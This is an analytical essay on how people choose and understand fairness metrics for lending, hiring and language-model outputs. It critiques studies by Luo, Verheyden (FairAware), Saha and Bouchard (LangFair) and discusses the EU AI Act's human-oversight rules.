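Twenty people used different metrics for different features. One of them used consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender and a combination of two metrics for loan purpose. People often had clear reasons for their choices. They tended to pick counterfactual fairness for features they thought should make no difference, such as age or telephone. Those who picked equalized odds for foreign workers wanted to protect both qualified and unqualified applicants.

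Fewer people wanted custom metrics than the table suggests. All 28 choices of a custom metric came from 10 people, one of whom made eight. Most combined metrics that were already on the list. Five combined equal opportunity with the true negative rate (the share of unqualified people the model rejects). If two groups have the same true negative rate, the model also approves the same share of unqualified people in each, which is what predictive equality requires. If these participants meant to compare groups, they had reinvented equalized odds, which combines equal opportunity and predictive equality, without recognising it on the list. A better explanation of the listed metrics might have helped them more than a custom metric.

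### Strict limits on small numbers

Most participants set strict thresholds. Those who applied counterfactual fairness to the telephone attribute would let it change an average of 4.75% of decisions, or about nine of the 200 test applicants. Those who applied equalized odds to foreign-worker status allowed an average gap of 3.2 percentage points, compared with the 10 that developers commonly allow. A few were much more lenient, and one set a 40% threshold for a custom metric.

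Luo and colleagues interpret the low figures as a sign of high expectations. But the researcher had asked for "the maximum level of unfairness" that participants would accept, and participants lost nothing by being strict, as in the earlier team negotiations.

Such limits are also hard to apply to so few people. One screen in the tool compared applicants who had been in their job for more than four years. The model rated 74 of the 81 labelled male as good credit (91%), and 14 of the 15 labelled female (93%). The gap of 2 points is within a 3.5-point limit. If the model had rejected one more woman, her group's rate would have fallen to 87% and the gap would have been nearly 5 points, which exceeds the limit. A lender with thousands of applicants could use a 3.5-point limit because a single decision would barely change the rates.

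### Why four people were excluded

The four people excluded from the analysis thought a fair model was one that judged whether applicants could afford the loan. They selected features the model ought to use, such as the loan amount, while the other 26 selected features on which it ought not to discriminate. Combining the two sets of answers would have made no sense, because selecting a feature meant something different in each. Luo and colleagues also set aside some answers from three of the 26, who wanted certain features left out of the model altogether.

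These exclusions are reasonable, but they limit the study to how people choose metrics if they already judge fairness by outcomes, so it can't show how common that view is. Seven of the 30 people recruited wanted at least some rules about what the model could use. The exclusions also help to explain why the loan amount was the only feature that none of the remaining 26 selected. They probably didn't affect the finding that nobody chose demographic parity, because the four people excluded showed no interest in comparing groups.

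The tool had no place to enter rules about what information the model may use. The building study provided a place for such rules, and 12 of its 18 participants wrote them.

### Four ways to build a criterion

Participants in the building study first explained what fairness meant to them. Researchers then showed them cards describing the eight metrics, as examples of how to turn an idea into a number. Next, participants used a four-module prototype that immediately showed whether the model met their criteria. Each participant created between one and five criteria, for a total of 47.

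| Module | What the participant does | Criteria of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Existing metric | Chooses features, the people to protect, one of the eight metrics and a threshold | 15 |
| Combined metrics | Joins metrics with "and" or "or", puts them in order of priority, or gives each a weight | 8 |
| New outcome metric | Builds a formula from the model's prediction, the true outcome and any features | 6 |
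| Rule about features | States whether a feature may count, how much, or whether it may count more than another | 18 |

Many participants valued being able to define groups themselves. One protected people over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers using these data usually protect only the younger group. Everyone who combined metrics joined them with "and", so the model had to satisfy all of them. Some of these combinations included demographic parity, which nobody in the pairing study had wanted.

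One of the new outcome metrics concerned foreign workers who had applied for short loans and whose true rating was bad. In the notation used for the earlier metrics, with D = 1 for a prediction of good credit and Y = 0 for truly bad credit, it reads:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, loan of up to 24 months, foreign worker) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, loan of up to 24 months, not a foreign worker)

This criterion is predictive equality limited to short loans. The limit is sensible, but it leaves even fewer people to compare. When a group had no members in the data, the prototype generated artificial applicants with realistic combinations of features. Participants with very specific criteria could therefore be judging the model partly by how it treated these artificial applicants.

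### One participant's rule, step by step

Another participant thought that a fair model should rely on financial history and ignore gender and age. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of good credit. If w stands for a feature's weight, the participant's criterion has five parts:

- w(credit history) ≠ 0
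- w(savings) ≠ 0
- w(gender) = 0
- w(age) = 0
- w(credit history) > w(f), for every other feature f

The first two parts require the model to use credit history and savings. The next two let gender and age stay in the data but give them no influence on the decision. The last makes credit history count more than anything else.

Suppose a model's weights are 0.9 for credit history, 0.6 for savings, 0.4 for job, 0.1 for gender and 0 for age. The model breaks only the rule about gender. Luo and colleagues' formula requires all five parts to hold, so the model fails. But the prototype scored rules about features by the percentage the model followed, here 80%. A participant who set a threshold of 25% would see the model described as fair even though it used gender. Few people would expect a threshold to work that way for a rule they regard as absolute.

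The last part has a different problem because a weight can be negative, which means that the feature counts against the applicant. If the size of the monthly instalments had a weight of −1.2, it could affect decisions more than credit history does, but the formula would rank it as less important because −1.2 is less than credit history's 0.9. Comparing the weights without their minus signs would fix this if all the features were on the same scale.

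### Does leaving gender out make a model fair?

Ten of the 18 rules about features banned certain features from the model's training. One participant banned gender, foreign-worker status and telephone. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and American lenders already apply it to characteristics such as race and gender to comply with fair-lending law. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that these lenders' algorithms can still favour some groups.

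A model that doesn't use gender can still approve men and women at different rates, usually because other features are correlated with gender. Suppose 40% of the women who apply to a lender work part-time, compared with 10% of the men. If the lender's model doesn't use gender and approves 80% of full-time workers and 50% of part-time workers, it will approve 68% of the women and 77% of the men. Despite this 9-point gap, the model complies with a ban on using gender and passes the simple counterfactual test, in which only the applicant's gender is changed. Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on whether part-time workers default more often.

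In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) looked for features that could stand in for gender in the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. They removed gender from the data and trained a separate model to predict it from the remaining features. Given one random man and one random woman, the best version told them apart correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Age, marital status and credit limit were among the features that helped predict gender.

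The evidence from Navya and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the lending models contained hidden discrimination. A score of 65% means that the other features contain some information about gender, but it doesn't show that the lending models used this information against women. Those models did well on the standard group metrics, with an impact ratio as high as 0.99. The study is better evidence that stand-ins are hard to remove. Credit limit was also one of the most useful features for predicting default, so banning it would probably make the predictions worse.

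If the lender stops collecting gender, nobody can calculate the 68% and 77% or see the gap. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated lending under three kinds of law. One let lenders collect and use gender, another let them collect it but not use it in decisions, and the third prohibited collecting it. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022), a summary of the research, concludes that collecting protected information may reduce discrimination and increase profits. This could happen if women repay more reliably than men with the same income, because a model that doesn't use gender would then underrate them.

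The German credit data are an example of the measurement problem. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that the older version contains severe coding errors and that nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it, because single men share a code with women who were not single. Both of Luo's studies used the older version, so when their tools compared "male" and "female" applicants, they were comparing two mixed groups. This doesn't invalidate what participants said they wanted, but it means the studies never properly tested their gender criteria.

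### What participants could say in reply

A ban on using gender is partly a rule about which reasons a lender may act on. A lender that rejects a woman because she is a woman wrongs her even if it approves equal shares of women and men, and demographic parity would not detect this. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) describes a ban on protected features and their proxies as perhaps the most lenient way to implement U.S. equal credit law.

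Participants also wrote rules about features that aren't protected. The person who banned gender and foreign-worker status also banned the telephone feature, since having a landline could well be a proxy for wealth or for how recently someone arrived. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that lenders should remove proxies if doing so doesn't reduce accuracy, and that a ban also seems desirable if it greatly reduces discrimination with only a small loss of accuracy. Banning the telephone feature might meet that test, but banning credit limit probably wouldn't.

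Some participants anticipated that measuring fairness might require data on gender. One asked why anyone needed to collect it, then conceded that there might be "statistical reasons". Another wanted the model to receive gender but give it no influence. Giving gender a weight of zero has the same effect on applicants as leaving it out, but the lender keeps the records an auditor needs to compare women with men.

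One participant wrote a criterion for gender that may be the best answer to the objection. It requires that changing a person's gender never changes the prediction, and that men and women have equal chances of a good rating. The model in the part-time example would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because its treatment of part-time work gives men and women different chances. Setting an easier cut-off for women would violate the first requirement, so the lender would have to reconsider how it treats part-time work. This could make the predictions less accurate, but it would directly address the use of part-time work as a stand-in for gender. Eight of the 18 participants wrote rules about features as well as criteria for outcomes, so many of them were not relying on a ban alone.

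### What it takes to get 47 criteria

Sessions took about 110 minutes each in the pairing study and about 95 in the building study. The 18 building sessions took more than 28 hours in total, or 36 minutes per criterion, not counting transcription or analysis. At 95 minutes each, sessions with 400 borrowers would take one researcher about 16 working weeks.

The prototype couldn't express a ban on training the model with a particular feature, or a criterion based on the model's overall errors. Together these account for 13 of the 47 criteria, including the most common type of rule about features. When the prototype didn't support a criterion, a researcher wrote code during the session so that the participant could see the result. A charity or bank that copied the prototype would also need a programmer to do this during sessions.

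The researchers' help makes it harder to know whose idea a criterion was. Three participants proposed limits on the false negative rate, the share of truly good applicants whom the model rates as bad. Luo and colleagues say that participants arrived at this measure independently. The participants may well have thought of the principle that a lender shouldn't turn away good customers, but because researchers helped put unsupported ideas into a measurable form, the formula is weaker evidence of what people without AI training can produce. The false negative rate also doesn't compare groups. If a lender had 90 qualified male applicants and 10 qualified female applicants, and rejected all the women and none of the men, its false negative rate would be only 10%.

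Participants in the pairing study gave the tool an average of 61.83 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, below the usual benchmark of 68. Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to low marks on questions about needing support, which they expected because they had designed the tool for use with a researcher present. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the tool isn't ready for people to use alone. Nine participants said that understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort.

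In the building study, the average workload was 7.00 on a scale that goes up to 21, which Luo and colleagues describe as low. But this figure averages six ratings, including physical demand, which was low (2.72), as expected for clicking on a screen. Mental demand averaged 11.89 and effort 10.61, which suggests fairly hard work.

The same participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz of ten multiple-choice questions about fairness. They took it only after a long session in which a researcher had explained every metric, so the score doesn't measure how much they learned or what they would have understood without help. Fourteen of the 18 also had a degree.

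Luo and colleagues suggest acting on people's answers by adopting the most popular pairs of features and metrics, letting people negotiate, or trying to satisfy everyone at once, and they acknowledge drawbacks to each. Popularity would be a poor guide in their own study. The most common pairing of a feature with a listed metric was counterfactual fairness for the telephone feature, chosen by six people. More people were worried about gender, but they disagreed about how to measure fairness for it, so a lender that counted votes for each pair would test the telephone feature first.

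## FairAware: spotting a bias without understanding the metric

People can choose a fairness metric, set a threshold and argue for both without understanding what the metric measures. In the pairing study on credit ratings, Luo and colleagues had people think aloud and asked follow-up questions, so they could hear how someone interpreted a metric. A recruitment agency that gives its staff a fairness dashboard probably won't provide that kind of help. A 2026 study of FairAware, one such dashboard, tested how much people understand when they work alone.

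### Earlier tests of understanding

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, ran two online surveys before most of the tools for non-experts existed. Participants read about a decision, such as whom to hire, and a rule the manager had to follow to be fair. The rule was a fairness metric in everyday words. Participants then answered nine questions about its consequences. One asked whether demographic parity always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It doesn't, because the most qualified people may not be spread across the groups in the required proportions.)

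The first survey tested 147 people on demographic parity, and they averaged 6.2 correct answers out of 9. Afterwards, 57 of them said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule. Those 57 averaged under 5, compared with about 7 for those who used only the rule. They were also worse at explaining the rule, so many of them had probably misunderstood it rather than rejected it.

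In the second survey, each of 349 people saw one of four rules. The average score was 53%, which is weak because seven of the nine original questions were true/false or yes/no, and a guesser would get about half of those right. People did worst on a version of equal opportunity that required the manager to turn down the same share of qualified women and qualified men. This is the same condition as hiring the same share of each, so the negative wording may have caused the low scores. The comparison between rules is also shaky because Saha and colleagues dropped questions that didn't fit well with the rest, which left four for this rule and eight for equalized odds.

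People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school, after allowing for which rule they saw. In the first survey, people who felt sure they could apply the rule also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but in the second, confidence and score were unrelated.

### A dashboard for job matching

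In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to job seekers. They designed it with specialists in human resources (HR), including staff from a company with over 15,000 employees. If the algorithm is biased, some people will never hear about jobs they could have had, even though it doesn't reject anyone.

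FairAware gives its four metrics plainer names.

| Name in FairAware | What it measures for a group | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | Its rate of suggestions minus the average rate | Demographic parity |
| Impact ratio | Its rate divided by that of the most favoured group | Impact ratio |
| Consistency | How often similar candidates get the same result | Consistency |
| What-if fairness | How often changing only a protected feature would change the result | Counterfactual fairness |

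The home page lists the three groups that come out worst. Below it, the user can pick a feature, such as age, and see the four metrics for each age band on green, orange or red backgrounds. The user can also combine two features to look at a group such as women aged 18 to 33. Pointing at a number shows a one-sentence explanation, and clicking the number opens a chart. FairAware hides the results for very small groups because people in an early trial missed the warnings on those results and read the numbers as usual.

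On the experiment page, the user can redraw the age bands or change how much each metric counts. Another page shows a causal graph like the one in FairHIL, with thicker arrows for stronger relationships. The graph is meant to help users who have found a bias work out what causes it. Calling it causal is an overstatement, though, because the arrows show correlations, and two features can be correlated without either causing the other.

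### How the weights can change the verdict

FairAware also combines the four metrics into one overall fairness score. It first converts each metric to a common scale on which higher is better, then takes a weighted average:

Overall score = w₁ × group balance + w₂ × impact ratio + w₃ × consistency + w₄ × what-if fairness

The four weights add up to 1. Suppose the converted scores for candidates aged 54 and over are 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. With equal weights, the overall score is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.84. A user who cares most about the impact ratio might choose weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.16 + 0.095 = 0.77, although the algorithm hasn't changed.

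The weights can also change which group looks worst. The table adds invented scores for a younger group.

| | 54 and over | 18 to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| What-if fairness | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Overall score, equal weights | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Overall score, impact ratio weighted 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

With equal weights, the younger group comes out worse. With most of the weight on the impact ratio, the older group does.

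Equal weights aren't neutral either, because group balance and the impact ratio both come from the same rates of suggestions, which then account for half of the total. An average also lets a good result on one metric make up for a bad result on another. An overall score as high as 0.84 could include an impact ratio that fails the four-fifths rule.

The effect could be large in the data Verheyden and colleagues used. They generated 10,000 artificial candidates and planted biases that HR staff had described in interviews. For example, women have two fewer skills on average. There are 18 skills in all, and the algorithm scores candidates by the share of a vacancy's required skills they have, so having two fewer lowers the expected score by 2/18, or 11 percentage points. Group balance and the impact ratio should detect this. What-if fairness probably wouldn't, because changing only a woman's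 gender would leave her with the same skills and therefore the same suggestions. A user who gave all the weight to what-if fairness could make the bias against women disappear from the overall score.

### What 70 people understood

Verheyden and colleagues recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online. Participants first went through a nine-minute tutorial and took a test of understanding. They then spent about 17 minutes on three tasks: naming the group that experienced the most bias on a feature of their choice, setting the weights to match their own priorities, and finding another feature that might have influenced the bias. Finally, they retook the test.

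The test had nine questions, and six required written answers. One question described a group whose balance falls from 1.3% to −20% and asked what happens to the overall score. Another showed two overall scores and asked which set of weights had produced each. Participants also had to explain consistency and the impact ratio in their own words.

The median score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% after them. The improvement was statistically significant but small: the medians differ by less than half a point on a test worth 12.5 points. Some of it may have come from seeing the questions a second time, and no comparison group took the test twice without using the dashboard. But the first test came after the tutorial, so the improvement doesn't include anything participants learned from the tutorial. HR employees did no better than job seekers.

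Participants' scores on the impact ratio barely changed after they used the dashboard. Of the 70 participants, 43 chose the right meaning from a list, up from 40, but only 28 earned full marks for explaining it, down from 29. In the first test, 16 of the 40 who chose the right meaning scored nothing for their explanation, even though the right answer was still on the screen.

Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for the feature they had chosen. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but neither test score predicted success. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people spotted biases without necessarily understanding the metrics.

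This is plausible because the task required little understanding. The dashboard displayed the overall scores, and the right answer was the group with the lowest one, so a participant could find it by comparing scores without knowing how they were calculated. The researchers had to check whether a participant had changed the weights, since that could change the right answer.

### How far the conclusion holds

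Only four of the 28 unsuccessful participants named the wrong group. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically naming the feature ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). Eight others were too vague, one named a metric and one didn't know. Of the 46 people who clearly named a group, 42 were right. The success rate therefore reflects how carefully people read the question as much as their ability to find a bias. This may also be why time mattered, since careful people tend to take longer. The study doesn't show that making hurried people spend more time would improve their answers, although Verheyden and colleagues recommend longer use of the tool.

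Understanding may also matter more than the results suggest. Test scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points. For a comparison between 42 people and 28, the standard error is about:

23 × √(1/42 + 1/28) = 5.6 points

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 16 points, or 2.8 standard errors. If successful participants' true understanding were 10 points higher than the others', a study of this size would miss the difference more than half the time. The failure to find a link is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

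The test may have hidden a link between understanding the metric and spotting the bias, because a rough measure of understanding tends to make any real relationship look weaker. No established test of this kind existed, so the researchers wrote their own. Questions involving the overall score carry 72% of the marks, questions directly about what a metric means carry 16%, and questions on the causal graph carry 12%. A participant could know exactly what the impact ratio measures and still score badly after failing to work out how the preset weights affect the total. Answers to the two questions on the impact ratio were also only weakly related. In the first test, 45% of those who picked the right meaning got full marks for their explanation, compared with 37% of those who didn't pick it. The marking scheme gave credit for knowing that the ratio compares groups, whether or not the person could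 interpret a value such as 0.75.

Because the researchers planted the biases, they had a known pattern to check the tool against, but real data would be messier. Participants also had only one session, with nothing at stake. They rated the mental demand at 6.2 out of 7, and several complained about the amount of information. People who used the dashboard every month at work might understand it much better over time, or they might start relying only on the colours.

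The study more strongly supports a narrower point, that an organisation can't assume staff who correctly name the worst-off group could also choose the weights or explain the result to someone who lost out. The weights and the causal graph are meant for those harder tasks. Only ten participants used the causal graph for its intended task. Of the seven who called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, two used it for that task, and two others misread it in the test.

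### Feeling that you understand

Verheyden and colleagues also asked people how well they thought they understood the dashboard. These answers correlated less with final test scores (0.26) than with how comfortable people already were with fairness metrics (0.51). People who found the session demanding felt they understood less, but their test scores weren't significantly lower.

One confident participant justified an answer with "because it is very clear", while others who gave thoughtful answers rated their own understanding as moderate or lost marks by hesitating. If an organisation asked its staff whether they understood the dashboard, those who had seen such things before would give the most reassuring answers.

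Some of the mismatch comes from the questions. One of the four statements that measured felt understanding was roughly "I don't understand exactly how the system works, but I know how to use it to get insights". Someone who agrees with that and then fails to explain the overall score has described themselves accurately and isn't overconfident. The other statements were also about using or following the system, and none mentioned a fairness metric. With 70 people, a gap as large as the one between 0.51 and 0.26 would also arise by chance about 7% of the time. The size of the mismatch is therefore uncertain, but it is probably real, since Saha and colleagues also found confidence to be a poor guide in their larger survey.

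Experts can misread metrics too. Verheyden and colleagues give the example of people who mistake a high impact ratio for a sign of fairness, when according to them it is a sign of unfairness. But by their own definition, a ratio below 0.8 is the warning sign and a high one is good, so the people in the example would be right, at least by this metric.

### Checking understanding, and whose opinion should count

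Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short comprehension checks into the tool. A pop-up might ask what would happen to the overall score if a group's balance got worse, and anyone who answered wrongly would see a brief explanation. The checks would take little effort to add and would catch some misunderstandings before they affected a decision. The researchers haven't tested whether they work.

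How well such a check works depends largely on its questions. Their example is too easy, because the word "worse" almost gives away that the score would fall. The question from Saha and colleagues about hiring only the most qualified applicants is better because answering it requires knowing what the metric permits. A check for the impact ratio could describe an algorithm that suggests a job to 30% of men and 21% of women, then ask whether the ratio would change if the employer learned that half the women were unqualified. It wouldn't, because the impact ratio ignores qualifications. Someone who gets this wrong may be about to choose a metric that doesn't measure what they care about.

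The second proposal is more controversial. When an organisation combines many people's opinions into one policy, Verheyden and colleagues would give more weight to those who understand the metrics. Their reason is that someone who has misread a metric can argue for it forcefully and lead a group negotiation to a result that nobody would want if they understood it.

But the survey by Saha and colleagues suggests that people with less education would lose influence. Suppose a panel has four graduates who each score 59% on a comprehension test and six people who left school early and each score 45%, the same 14-point gap as in the survey. If votes count in proportion to scores, the graduates' share rises from 40% to 47%. If the organisation instead sets a pass mark of 50%, the graduates make every decision. The panel would then be ignoring the people with the most at stake, since Saha and colleagues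 expect biased algorithms to do the most harm to marginalised people and to threaten the jobs of those with the least education.

In both their surveys, people who understood a rule less objected to it less, though the relationship in the second was very weak. Weighting by comprehension could therefore give critics of a metric slightly more influence, while reducing the influence of less educated people. In the FairAware study, this weighting wouldn't have favoured HR employees over job seekers, because the two groups had similar scores.

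It would be fairer to judge each opinion by the knowledge it requires. Someone who recommends the impact ratio over consistency should know what each one measures, but a woman who has returned to work after raising children doesn't need that knowledge to report that employers hold the gap in her employment against her. Discounting her opinion because she couldn't match overall scores to preset weights would lose the knowledge the organisation had invited her to share. Whoever writes the test decides which knowledge counts, and most of the marks in this one were for knowing how FairAware calculates its total.

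Verheyden and colleagues also suggest testing people before a group discussion and teaching them whatever they have misunderstood. This takes more work than weighting votes by test scores, but it doesn't reduce anyone's influence. If someone still doesn't understand a metric after a good explanation, the organisation could ask which outcomes they would accept and have an analyst find a metric that matches them.

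### What EU law will require

Verheyden and colleagues write that the EU AI Act "now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems". As of December 2026, this isn't yet true for hiring. The requirement was due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law passed in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as reasons for reducing the burden on companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one of these standards, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development.

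When the duty takes effect, it will fall on the provider of a high-risk system and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which may have affected the students who used HAAC. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

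Neither article mentions fairness metrics or requires a comprehension test. Verheyden and colleagues argue that a confident user who has read the dashboard once without understanding the metrics doesn't provide the "meaningful human oversight" the Act requires. Article 14 doesn't use that phrase, but it does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Their argument is still reasonable, since someone who misreads a system's output can hardly oversee it effectively. But the output in Article 14 is the job suggestion, and a recruiter could interpret that correctly without knowing what consistency means. Finding discrimination, however, usually means comparing groups, and whoever does that needs to understand the comparison.

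Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, argue that preventing discrimination is one of the purposes of human oversight under the Act, because Article 14 aims to reduce risks to fundamental rights. They conclude that the Act only partly supports this purpose. The weaknesses they identify include how it divides duties between providers and deployers and its lack of a rule on how long oversight must last.

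The duty also won't cover every job-matching tool. In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a system is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to job seekers, but not if candidates use it themselves to find vacancies and only they see the recommendations. The algorithm in the FairAware study could be either, depending on who ran it. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the examples aren't exhaustive and may change, and a system can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision.

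The July law made two other changes that affect people who check for bias. Organisations now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough. This weakens one legal reason to pay for the kind of training FairAware's users seemed to need. The law also lets more organisations process especially sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, when this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this, but now organisations that use those systems can too, as can providers and users of other AI. EU data protection law counts ethnicity and health as especially sensitive, but not age or gender, so the change matters most to auditors who want to compare ethnic groups or check how a system treats people with disabilities.

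## Choosing fairness metrics for what a language model produces

FairAware can calculate its metrics for job matching because the algorithm either suggests a vacancy or doesn't, and the data record each candidate's age and gender. A language model that writes reference letters meets neither condition. A letter that praises a nurse's warmth might help her get one job and hurt her chances of getting another, so there is no single favourable outcome to count. Often there is no correct answer either. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, asking what salary a new employee should open with. The right figure depends partly on how hard someone wants to bargain, so an auditor has no correct answer from which to calculate equal opportunity or equalized odds. Chat logs also seldom record the gender or ethnicity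 of the person affected, who may be the user or, as with a reference letter, someone the user describes.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the strict sense these metrics define. A lender can test its model on its own applicants, but a chatbot serves many populations and tasks, and a model that treats two groups equally in one population may not do so in another. Hiding protected features doesn't work, because models can infer a writer's age, gender and location from ordinary text. Combining systems can also make them unfair. One model might write equally good letters for women and men, and another might screen all letters by one rule, but together they could still favour men if the second model rewards a phrase that the first uses more often for them. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their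 argument isn't a mathematical proof, and it rules out only a general guarantee of fairness. They still consider it worthwhile to test a model in one particular use, which is what most auditors are trying to do.

### Three ways to turn a letter into a number

Auditors test one use by converting the text into something they can count or compare. Suppose an auditor again collects 50 letters each for Maria and Mark, the two nurses. She can classify the letters, for example with a sentiment classifier or by counting those that praise clinical skill. She can force a choice by telling the model to end each letter with "Recommend" or "Do not recommend". Or she can pair letters whose prompts differ only in the name and measure how similar the texts are. The results below are invented.

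| Conversion | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Classify by sentiment | 49 of 50 positive for each name | No bias |
| Classify by praise for clinical skill | 22 of 50 for Maria, 35 of 50 for Mark | Bias against Maria |
| Force a choice | "Recommend" in all 100 letters | No bias |
| Compare paired letters | Average similarity of 0.48 out of 1 | Large difference |

Praise for skill has an impact ratio of 22/35, or 0.63, which would fail the four-fifths rule, while the forced choice satisfies demographic parity exactly. A model that has just written a kind letter will nearly always recommend the nurse, so the forced choice hides the difference in what the letters praise. The forced choice is a better test of a system that has to choose, such as an AI agent that picks one candidate.

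The similarity score needs the most care. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If L is the length of that sequence, and the texts contain m and n words, then:

Similarity = 2 × (L/m) × (L/n) / (L/m + L/n)

Replacing names with a neutral marker keeps them from counting as a difference. "Maria is a warm and caring nurse" and "Mark is a skilled and careful nurse" then share five of their seven words in order, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. "Mark is a kind and gentle nurse" would also score 0.71 against Maria's sentence, although it describes him in much the same way, so the score can't distinguish a stereotyped difference from a change of synonyms. Like AuditLLM's score, it also needs a baseline, since pairs of letters for Maria might have an average similarity of only 0.50.

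*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) found that real models can also look fair or biased depending on the task. The team tested four models, all now old, with identities such as "female" or "refugee". In a multiple-choice quiz, only 5 of 720 comparisons between identities were statistically significant, and only 2 after correction for the number of tests. When the models graded a user's answer as right or wrong, there were several significant gaps between women and men. When the models suggested a salary, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance, and the models often suggested less for women.

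But the tasks differ in more than their format. In the quiz, the researchers told the model that it was a woman or a man, while in the other tasks the user stated an identity. A model may treat female users differently even if it does well on the quiz when told it is a woman. It can also be hard to say which outcome is "favourable". In the grading task, wherever the gap was significant, the models called women's answers correct more often, even when the answers were wrong. Women did better by demographic parity, but a student who is told that her wrong answer is right loses a chance to learn.

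### LangFair: matching the metric to the use

LangFair is an open-source toolkit from the American health company CVS Health. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) sets out its decision framework, which draws on the Aequitas fairness tree but adds branches for generated text. The auditor starts with a use case, which is one model and a representative sample of the prompts it will receive. She then specifies the type of task, whether the prompts mention protected groups, and what stakeholders consider fair.

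| Task | When the metrics apply | What LangFair measures |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | Always | Share of toxic replies, share of stereotyped replies, and how often stereotyped words appear with each group's words |
| Writing text | Prompts mention a group, and replies shouldn't depend on it | Similarity and sentiment of paired replies |
| Classifying people | Groups should be selected equally often | Demographic parity and impact ratio |
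| Classifying people | Groups should face equal error rates | False negatives if selection helps people, false positives if it hurts them |
| Recommending items | Prompts mention a group, and recommendations shouldn't depend on it | Overlap and order of the paired lists |

For the nurses' letters, the auditor would measure toxicity and stereotypes. The auditor would also measure the difference between paired letters, because a letter shouldn't depend on the nurse's gender. Bouchard contrasts two advice systems to show why that condition matters. Career advice should be the same for women and men, so the auditor compares paired replies. Medical advice may rightly differ, for instance on which cancers to screen for, so the auditor leaves out that comparison.

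In the classification branch, Bouchard treats a rejected loan as a punishment and therefore tells the auditor to measure false positives. This works only if "positive" means rejection. If the auditor's data use 1 for approval, as in the earlier lending examples, the false positives are bad loans that the lender approved, and she will measure the wrong error.

One of the stereotype metrics can also miss stereotypes, because opposite associations cancel out. For each stereotyped word, it takes the logarithm of how much more often the word appears near one group's words than near the other's, then averages the results. If "caring" appears twice as often near women's words and "skilled" twice as often near men's, their values are 0.69 and −0.69. The average is zero, which Bouchard's definition counts as perfectly fair. An auditor should therefore look at the values for individual words.

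Bouchard tested five models from OpenAI and Google, since superseded, on five sets of prompts, with about 25,000 replies for each combination of model and prompt set. GPT-4o gave toxic replies to 18.1% of prompts chosen to provoke them, 0.3% of harmless prompts from the same collection and almost none of the requests to summarise a dialogue. A company that used the provocative prompts to judge a summarising tool would greatly overestimate its toxicity. Using the wrong prompts could also make a company underestimate other problems, because the stereotype classifier flagged 8.9% of GPT-4o's summaries but 2.9% of its replies to the harmless prompts.

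The toxicity figures don't fully support Bouchard's conclusion that results vary much more between sets of prompts than between models. On the provocative prompts, the share of toxic replies ranged from 18.1% for GPT-4o to 64.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That 46-point gap is larger than the variation between prompt sets for four of the five models. The choice of model therefore matters as well as the choice of prompts, particularly if users are likely to provoke the model.

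The paired comparisons raise the same problem as the nurses' letters. For open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as a..." and "The woman should work as a...", the replies barely differed in sentiment, but their average similarity was only 0.51 to 0.57. Bouchard takes the low similarity as a sign that the models respond differently to women and men. But the results include no baseline for two replies to the *same* prompt, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation.

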